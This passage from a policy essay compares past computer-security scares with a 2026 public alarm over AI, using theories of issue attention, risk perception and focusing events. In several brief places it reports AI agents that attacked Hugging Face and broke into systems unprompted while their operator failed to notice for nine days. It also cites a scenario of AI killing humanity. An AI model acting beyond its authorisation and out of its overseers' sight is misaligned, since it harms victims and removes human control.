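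Congress passed its first computer crime law in October 1984. The ABA Journal's *As federal anti-hacking law turns 35* calls it "partly informed" by the film *WarGames*. But Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, and it had failed twice, largely because members feared it gave the federal government too much power. *Computer Crime* (1986), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, traced some of the motivation to "finally take action" to publicity about hackers, but said people had greatly exaggerated the danger from teenagers. So the scare helped Congress pass a narrower version of an old proposal. The 1984 law covered classified information and the computers of banks and the federal government, but left out most private companies.

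In 1986 Congress expanded the law into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law against hacking. The act forbids people to use a computer "without authorization" but doesn't define the phrase, and courts have disagreed about what it means. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants to narrow the law. Its *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) points out that only about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet when Congress passed the act.

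Reagan's directive met more resistance. Congress's auditors approved of it in GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), as a positive step in line with what Glickman's subcommittee had asked for. But it gave the NSA, a spy agency barred from spying on Americans, a role in protecting civilian computers. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, got Congress to pass a law that overrode the directive. The NSA and an interagency committee that began with the 1984 directive kept their roles in protecting the most sensitive government systems. Presidents have since reorganised and renamed the committee, and HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that Trump has now re-established it with updated powers.

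### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, computers at American universities and laboratories began to slow down. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another on its own. It spread by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing weak passwords, and using connections between computers that accepted each other's users without a password.

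Morris had meant the worm to spread quietly. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, but an administrator could have stopped it by programming the computer to falsely report one. So Morris had the worm ignore that report one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until the machines could do little but run them.

Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the usual figure of 6,000 came from an estimate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that 10% of its own machines were infected. Somebody then applied that share to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet, though MIT may have had a larger share of vulnerable machines than other places. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost between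 $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that a few changes would have made it far more harmful.

The response was chaotic because nobody was in charge of the internet. Users didn't know whom to tell, and many sites disconnected from the network, which also cut them off from the fixes others were posting. A warning sent from Harvard at 3:34 a.m. took 26 hours to reach MIT, a few kilometres away. University programmers removed the worm from most sites within two days, with little help from the government.

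On 8 November more than 75 researchers and administrators met to review what had happened, and their first recommendation was to set up a central coordination centre. As proposed in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), the centre would take reports around the clock, coordinate repairs, and confirm that a repair came from the person who claimed to have sent it. By early December the Pentagon's research agency was setting one up at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. It became the first computer emergency response team, or CERT, and many countries later founded their own.

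The worm had exposed problems that the CERT did not solve. More than a month after the attack, several software makers had reportedly not supplied fixes for the two flaws, and some sites didn't install the fixes they had. Maintainers in 2026 had the same trouble keeping up with the flaws AI was finding.

Prosecutors now had a use for the law that had followed *WarGames*, though GAO had doubts about it because it was untested against a program like Morris's and some of its terms were undefined. A jury convicted Morris in January 1990, and the judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. He appealed, arguing that he had not meant to do any damage, but the appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into the computers without permission.

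The press was very interested in the worm for a short time. According to the Pentagon's review, almost every affected site had lost "an inordinate amount of time" to reporters. But most Americans had never used the internet, so the worm didn't affect their lives, and CERT existed because of a few hundred specialists and officials.

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. It could then miscalculate a pension or reject a valid credit card. The danger was unusual because everyone knew the date it would arrive. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on preparations, and worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion.

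The Y2K bug caused very little damage. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The errors were serious for those families, but there were no widespread power cuts or bank failures.

One reading is that the repairs worked. Programmers had fixed real faults, and a computer that failed a test in 1998 would presumably have failed in 2000 without repairs. The other reading is that consultants and officials had exaggerated the danger. The economist John Quiggin argued for this view in *The Y2K scare* (2005), pointing to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had done much less than the United States or Australia and did not suffer noticeably more. Many small businesses and American schools had also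 done little and had few problems.

A quiet New Year in America says almost nothing about which reading is right, because both predict it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of a quiet night if the danger was real ÷ chance of a quiet night if it was exaggerated)

Suppose that, after thorough repairs, a quiet night had a 90% chance if the danger had been real and a 99% chance if it had been exaggerated. The ratio of those chances is about 0.9, so a quiet night should hardly change anyone's mind. In a country that repaired almost nothing, a real danger might have left only a 20% chance of a quiet night. The ratio would then be about 0.2, making a quiet night strong evidence of exaggeration. These percentages are invented, but they show why the argument depends on the countries that spent little.

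Those countries were an imperfect test, however, because many of them depended less on old, custom-built computer systems. They also benefited from software that American companies had already repaired, and they could start late and copy what others had learned. The largest and oldest systems probably needed the work, while many smaller organisations could have waited for something to break and then fixed it.

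The public mostly remembered that nothing had happened. When people heed a warning like this and fix the problem, the damage that would have proved the warning right never occurs, and those who paid for the repairs see only what they spent. Politicians have the same problem when they spend money on prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

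Public worry about the Y2K bug eased before January 1, 2000. In December 1998, about a third of Americans told Gallup they expected major problems. A year later, fewer than one in ten did, presumably because they had heard that the repairs were going well. The president's council on the problem and a special Senate committee both closed in 2000 because their work was done. The spending left newer computers and better lists of which systems mattered, but no permanent regulator.

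### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. They got in with a stolen password for an old account that required no second proof of identity. As a precaution, Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. It stayed shut for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, which made the shortage worse, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

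The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security for almost 20 years but had relied on voluntary guidelines. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered the main pipeline companies to report computer attacks to the government within 12 hours and to have somebody available at all hours to deal with them. In July it added requirements for protecting their systems. Companies complained that these were too rigid, and in 2022 the TSA rewrote them so that companies could choose how to meet its goals. Each order lasts a year. The TSA renewed them repeatedly, and in late 2024 it proposed a permanent regulation.

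Congress acted more slowly. In March 2022 it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours, which will take effect once officials have written the detailed rules. The attack's effect on public opinion is harder to judge. The queues had gone within weeks, and in an AP-NORC poll the autumn after the attack, about nine in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about hacking. But a single poll taken months later cannot show how many were already concerned before the attack.

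### Why did big data breaches leave less behind?

In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax admitted that hackers had stolen data on about 147 million Americans, including Social Security numbers. The hackers had used a software flaw for which a fix had been available for two months. The breach had far more victims than the Colonial attack. Equifax's chief executive left, and the company agreed to pay up to $700 million. Congress held angry hearings and then gave people the right to freeze their credit records for free, but it did not pass a general law on how companies must protect personal data.

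Perhaps people had heard too many such warnings. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, led by Brian Stanton, interviewed 40 ordinary computer users for *Security Fatigue* (2016). More than half expressed weariness with security without being asked about it. Yixin Zou and colleagues interviewed 24 people about the Equifax breach for *"I've Got Nothing to Lose"* (2018). Most knew of the breach, but few had done much to protect themselves. Some thought they had too little money to be worth robbing, and others were putting off action until something bad happened.

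These studies show that people are tired or passive, but not that repeated breaches made them so. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same people through several breaches. Other evidence suggests that fatigue isn't the only cause. In a 2016 RAND survey of about 2,000 adults, only 11% of those who had received a breach notice had stopped dealing with the company, but a majority had accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, so people will evidently act if it's easy. Others never hear the warning. In a 2021 study, Peter Mayer and colleagues showed 413 people which breaches had exposed their email addresses, and the participants had not known about 74% of those breaches.

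Knowing whom to blame may matter more than fatigue. Colonial's customers could see the empty pumps and knew the cause, but victims of identity theft rarely know which company lost their data, so voters have no obvious culprit to complain about.

### Which scares left something permanent?

| Scare | Direct harm | How long the immediate trouble lasted | Standing body or binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
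| *WarGames*, 1983 | None | No disruption | Directive on computer security, interagency committee, computer crime law |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 computers slowed | About two days at most sites | First CERT |
| Year 2000 bug | Scattered failures | Mostly days | No permanent regulator |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages in several states | Five days' shutdown; queues for a little longer | Mandatory security rules for pipelines |
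| Equifax, 2017 | Data on about 147 million people stolen | No visible end | Free credit freezes |

The amount of harm a scare caused poorly predicted whether it led to lasting change. The film *WarGames* did more for American computer security policy than the theft of data on nearly half the population. Lasting results came where somebody already had a plan or the power to act: Ware and the NSA had studied the problem for years, Ribicoff's bill had already been introduced in Congress, the Pentagon's research agency could pay for a CERT, and the TSA could give orders to pipeline companies without a new law. Agencies also acted faster than Congress. The CERT took about a month and the first pipeline order three weeks, while the two acts of Congress took 16 months after *WarGames* and ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

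As far as anyone can tell without regular polls, the public lost interest within weeks of the worm and the pipeline attack, but the new bodies kept working. The nuclear inspectors and the rules on gene splicing had outlasted public attention in much the same way. But none of the responses to these computer scares required a profitable industry to slow down. The CERT helped software users, and the TSA's orders caused pipeline companies some expense and trouble but let them pump as much fuel as before.

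## What makes a change in public concern last?

Social scientists have tried since the early 1970s to explain why the public can forget a danger within weeks while the rules that followed it last for decades. Six of their theories help in judging the AI alarm of 2026. Two explain why people lose interest, two explain why a small accident can frighten a whole country, and two explain why only a few events change the law.

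### Why people lose interest

The economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In the first of its five stages, a problem exists but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. Next, they slowly realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the problem's cause, as drivers do from the cars that cause smog. Some then get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and some get bored, just as a newer issue starts to compete for their attention. In the last stage, the problem gets little notice except for occasional revivals.

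Downs thought the agencies and programmes founded during the excitement "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed in 1972. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished the replacement in 1981, but Head Start, one of the Office's programmes for young children, still operates.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on the American government. It counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which a federal organisation opened, closed or was replaced, and sorted them by subject. Almost every subject had a clear peak decade. In the five subjects the paper singled out, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a problem rarely returns to complete obscurity. But the yearly rate fell in transport,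 one of the five, which had 59 changes in the 27 years before its peak decade, the 1960s, and 22 in the 12 and a half years after it.

Peters and Hogwood also compared the dates with 79 Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve subjects, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the decade after. On that timescale, a new federal AI agency by December 2026 would have been surprising.

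Wars don't fit the cycle, because the public can't get bored with a war that is still going on. The environment, Downs's own subject, is a harder case. Even Power Line, a conservative blog that cites him to explain the decline of environmentalism, notes that he expected this cycle to be longer than most. He thought pollution had unusual advantages as an issue, since it affected nearly everyone and people could blame it on a small group of rich "villains". But opinion kept changing after the first excitement. In the early 1970s *Farm Journal*, the most popular American farm magazine, was still attacking "dictatorial bureaucrats" and pesticide bans. The American Prospect's *great environmental awakening* (1992) used *Farm Journal* and a best-selling car magazine to illustrate how broadly Americans moved towards environmentalism over the next two decades. The environmental scientist Donella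 Meadows watched news coverage go through two full cycles of hype and backlash. Downs's theory therefore explains attention much better than opinion.

According to Downs, the problems that go through the cycle usually hurt only a minority, are caused by arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. The first two certainly applied to AI in 2026. But in September people were frightened and not confident of a quick solution. Evan Hubinger had just said that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to find one. Trump also raised the drawbacks of slowing down, mainly the risk of losing to China, almost as soon as the alarm began. If people tire of a problem because of the drawbacks of addressing it, rather than because their hopes were disappointed, interest in AI risk could decline quite early.

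The psychologist Amy Orben described a separate cycle for technology in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). A new technology spreads, and people fear what it will do, especially to children. Politicians ask scientists for answers, but the scientists have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start almost from scratch. Before they finish, a newer product arrives and people worry about that instead. Orben's evidence is historical. In 1941, for instance, a researcher described more than half of the children she had studied as severely addicted to crime dramas, and others later made similar claims about television, video games and smartphones.

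Gene splicing doesn't fit this pattern, because experiments soon eased the fear and officials could relax the rules. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit well either, because outside investigators published detailed findings about the agents within seven weeks, which is very fast compared with research on children and screens.

### Why a small accident can frighten people

Paul Slovic, another psychologist, studied what makes a danger feel serious. *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether those exposed could control them. Most of the differences between hazards were explained by two combinations of qualities, which Slovic called "dread" and "unknown risk". Dread covers lack of control, deadly consequences and the potential for catastrophe, while unknown risk covers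 dangers that are new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may come next. A train crash can kill many people without causing much public alarm because people understand trains, but a minor reactor accident makes them suspect that the operators do not understand their machine and that something worse could follow. This explains the reaction to the Hugging Face attack well. Nobody was hurt, but the agents were an unfamiliar kind of system, and for nine days their operator failed to notice what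 they were doing.

Dread explains changes over time less well. American concern about extinction by AI fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, though the prospect was no less frightening. Familiarity with chatbots might explain the fall, but it doesn't explain why concern rose again in June 2025, when people were even more familiar with them.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes how signals about a danger pass through "stations", including scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and groups of friends. Each station drops some of the information, adds an interpretation and passes the result on, so a signal can grow stronger or weaker. It tends to grow stronger when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree, and when the story is dramatic or calls up a powerful image such as a mushroom cloud. People are also more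 likely to believe a claim that several different sources repeat.

The effects then spread to others. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers soon fell by more than 25%.

Kasperson and colleagues listed some events that are likely to send a strong signal, and several resemble the events of September 2026. One is the resignation of an official on grounds of conscience, which leads people to conclude that managers are hiding the danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation fits, and three Anthropic colleagues then repeated his warning. Another is a scientific dispute, which can leave people thinking that the experts don't understand the danger. Two days after Coxon's post, Marcus assured readers that Anderson Cooper, the CNN presenter who had looked worried while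 interviewing Coxon, had no need to worry about that scenario. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that this kind of reassurance can cancel out a frightening message, even when the coverage is balanced.

They also expected views to polarise and harden once a danger becomes a campaign issue. Marcus saw signs of this within the same two days. People apparently on the right were attacking Coxon's character, and one widely shared thread called him, without real evidence, a Democratic operative.

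Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they had a "fledgling conceptual framework" rather than a full theory, and that is the framework's main weakness. Under the framework, the Equifax breach should have sent a strong signal because it had a huge number of victims and led to angry hearings, yet most people did little. Researchers can say afterwards that something weakened the signal, but a framework that allows for both a strong and a weak response isn't much help in predicting either.

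### Why only some events change the law

An issue can hold the public's attention and still fail to advance in a legislature. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) treated existing models of public issues as partial, complementary explanations. They argued that issues compete for attention from the media, the public and policymakers, and can stall at any of these stages. By December, AI risk had gained media attention but stalled in Congress.

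In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters have more effect than others. He examined focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that greater harm is possible. The public and officials learn of them at about the same time, so the industry responsible can't prepare its version of the story first. The attack on Hugging Face is an extreme example, because the public heard about it four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

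Birkland found that a focusing event has the most effect when an organised group is ready to use it. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed Congress for better preparation. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and the hearings that followed were mostly about relief for the victims. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill legislation for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the following year.

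This theory explains little when there is no sudden event. Scientists who worried about gene splicing obtained rules that have lasted half a century, even though they had no disaster to cite.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on most subjects hardly changes for years because a small circle of officials and interest groups controls it. The circle keeps control as long as people accept a favourable picture of the subject, such as the idea that nuclear power means progress. Its opponents can try to change that picture or take their case elsewhere, for example to a court, a state legislature or another committee of Congress. If this starts to work, each success brings in more opponents and policy can change very quickly. New institutions then keep the new policy in place for another long period. Baumgartner and Jones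 criticised Downs for neglecting how much those institutions shape later policy.

In later work, they and their colleagues measured annual changes in parts of the federal budget. They found far more tiny changes and far more enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones, than in the bell curve that random changes around an average would have formed. This is good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but it doesn't show when the next jump will come.

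Nuclear power, one of their main examples, only partly supports their argument. Coverage turned hostile and opponents found new places to fight, but reactor orders fell off largely for financial reasons. A policy can appear to collapse because its image changed when the actual cause is that its customers ran out of money.

The theory describes some of what opponents of AI development were doing in 2026. They described AI development as a group of companies gambling with people's lives, while the White House preferred to describe it as a race with China. After making no progress in Congress, some nonprofits went to court in San Francisco, and state attorneys general began their own inquiries.

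### Six conditions for lasting concern

Together, these researchers name six things that affect whether concern or its consequences last. The table compares each with events up to early December 2026.

| Condition | Who stresses it | Evidence from 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events keep happening | Downs, Kasperson and colleagues | New incidents or official warnings became public in every month from July to December. | Yes |
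| People can see the victims | Birkland | The agents' known victims were mainly companies and software projects, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt. | No |
| An organised group keeps pressing | Birkland, Baumgartner and Jones | Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in November. | Yes, so far |
| A new institution exists | Downs, Baumgartner and Jones | The named members of Trump's new task force all hold other demanding posts. | Barely |
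| Party leaders treat the danger as real | Kasperson and colleagues | Trump stopped short of calling AI risk a hoax by November but still opposed robust regulation. | Partly |
| Acting costs most people little | Downs | Amodei's proposed law would hold back the use of each new frontier model in research by 60 to 90 days. | Disputed |

The most important factor is probably that the security incidents lacked individual victims. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after the 2025 reports of suicides linked to chatbots, but not after the 2023 extinction statement. A family that has lost a child can testify to Congress for years, but a company has little reason to keep discussing stolen credentials once it has changed its passwords. Continuing incidents may also hold people's attention on AI without making them more afraid of an AI that nobody controls, because most of the autumn's warnings were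 about criminals using AI.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

The theories don't specify dates, so testing them on AI means choosing dates and measures. If Downs is right, far fewer news articles per month will mention both AI and extinction in the last three months of 2028 than in September 2026, perhaps less than half as many, but there should still be more than in the spring of 2026. The task force and the channel between Washington and Beijing should also still exist, or have successors.

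Orben's cycle also implies that coverage will fall, so a fall would fit both accounts. They differ on what remains afterward. If Orben is right, legislators in 2028 will be asking basic questions about some newer product, and research on AI agents will still be too thin to guide rules. She will have been wrong about AI if a major government has by then set a binding limit on agents based on published tests.

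Slovic's theory implies that people will react more strongly to an AI that acts on its own than to an ordinary crime that does more damage. The next time an AI agent breaks into a company without being told to, researchers could compare the news coverage with that of an ordinary data theft from the same year that hurt more people. If the theft got more coverage, that would be evidence against the theory.

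The ideas of Kasperson and colleagues are easiest to test on politics. In September 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry that AI would end humanity. If the two parties fight over AI in the 2028 presidential campaign, that gap should widen. AI companies that had no incidents should also face costs, such as higher insurance premiums, just as French cheesemakers were hurt by a problem in Switzerland.

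Birkland would expect hearings on AI agents to become rarer in a quiet year and to increase within six months of an incident with visible victims. If Congress ignored a serious incident even though organised groups were pressing it to act, that would be strong evidence against his theory. Baumgartner and Jones would expect Congress either to do almost nothing binding or to pass a major law, probably with a new agency to enforce it. A series of modest AI laws in 2027 and 2028 would suggest that they were wrong about AI policy, at least over a period as short as two years.

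### Mueller's list of failed predictions

Some people think there is a simpler answer in history, because earlier predictions of doom failed. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) listed several in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, published ten days after Coxon's resignation. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells later wrote that "the end of everything we call life" was near. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential scholars of international relations, was convinced that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nobody could prevent. Mueller added later fears of Japan, China and terrorism, and regarded fear of AI as the latest in the series.

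A list like this can show that eminent people are often far too confident about catastrophe. Morgenthau was certain of nuclear war, so decades without one are strong evidence against his prediction. The list can also show that public anxiety is a poor guide to the future. Both points are good reasons not to accept Hubinger's odds merely because he is an expert.

But several items on the list aren't failed predictions. *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) warned that people had to choose between getting rid of nuclear weapons and eventual extinction, a claim that would be hard to refute within a few decades. The prime minister was wrong about gas and the end of civilisation, but the next war did kill tens of millions of people. Mueller also approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint prevented some of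 the disasters, the warnings may have helped to bring about that restraint.

He jokes that if people are still here in ten years, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction will be free to claim that they were "90 percent right". The difficulty is real, because a 10% chance of extinction implies a 90% chance of survival and a 0.1% chance implies 99.9%, so ten safe years would hardly favour either estimate. Many such warnings together would be more informative. If 29 independent dangers each had a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.9²⁹, or slightly less than 5%. A long enough record of survival would therefore count against the people who gave those odds, if somebody had recorded every warning at the time.

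The first weakness of Mueller's argument is that he chose predictions people remember, and a famous person's failed prophecy of doom is easy to remember because it now looks foolish. A collection of only failed warnings can't show what share of all warnings fail. Scientists warned correctly about asbestos, leaded petrol and damage to the ozone layer, but those warnings don't appear on such lists. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, has a similar list of "panics", all of which it describes as wrong. One is a pundit's 2019 forecast of how deadly the next pandemic would be. Even if the number was too high, a pandemic did begin that winter. A fairer study would start with all the serious warnings published in, say, 1970, and check what happened to each.

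The second weakness applies only to extinction. If an earlier prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to add it to the list, so the list will never include a human extinction, whether the danger was tiny or humanity was extremely lucky. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this blind spot in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and argued that it leads people to underestimate this kind of risk.

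Philosophers disagree about how far that argument goes. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival may be some evidence that the dangers were small. Teruji Thomas defends a view like this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Catastrophes short of extinction leave survivors to record them, so the absence of any nuclear war since 1945 is evidence about the danger even if the absence of extinction is not.

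Forecasts with dates are easier to judge. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), his latest reply to Scott Alexander, begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write in 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. If that summer passes without such an attack, the scenario will have been wrong. But Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three, have no date, so they will hardly change if no attack happens that summer.

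Public interest fades after a false alarm, but also when engineers have fixed a real danger, or when the danger is still there and has become boring. Fading is about equally likely in all these cases, so it isn't evidence that a danger was imaginary, though people may take it that way. By Peters and Hogwood's count, government activity on welfare and transport fell after a peak in the 1960s, even though poverty and road deaths were real. To tell the cases apart, people need to know whether the harm happened and whether anyone did something to prevent it.

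The public can also show little concern about a large, well-documented danger. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues gave smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples of risks that drew surprisingly little public interest. Smoking alone was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.
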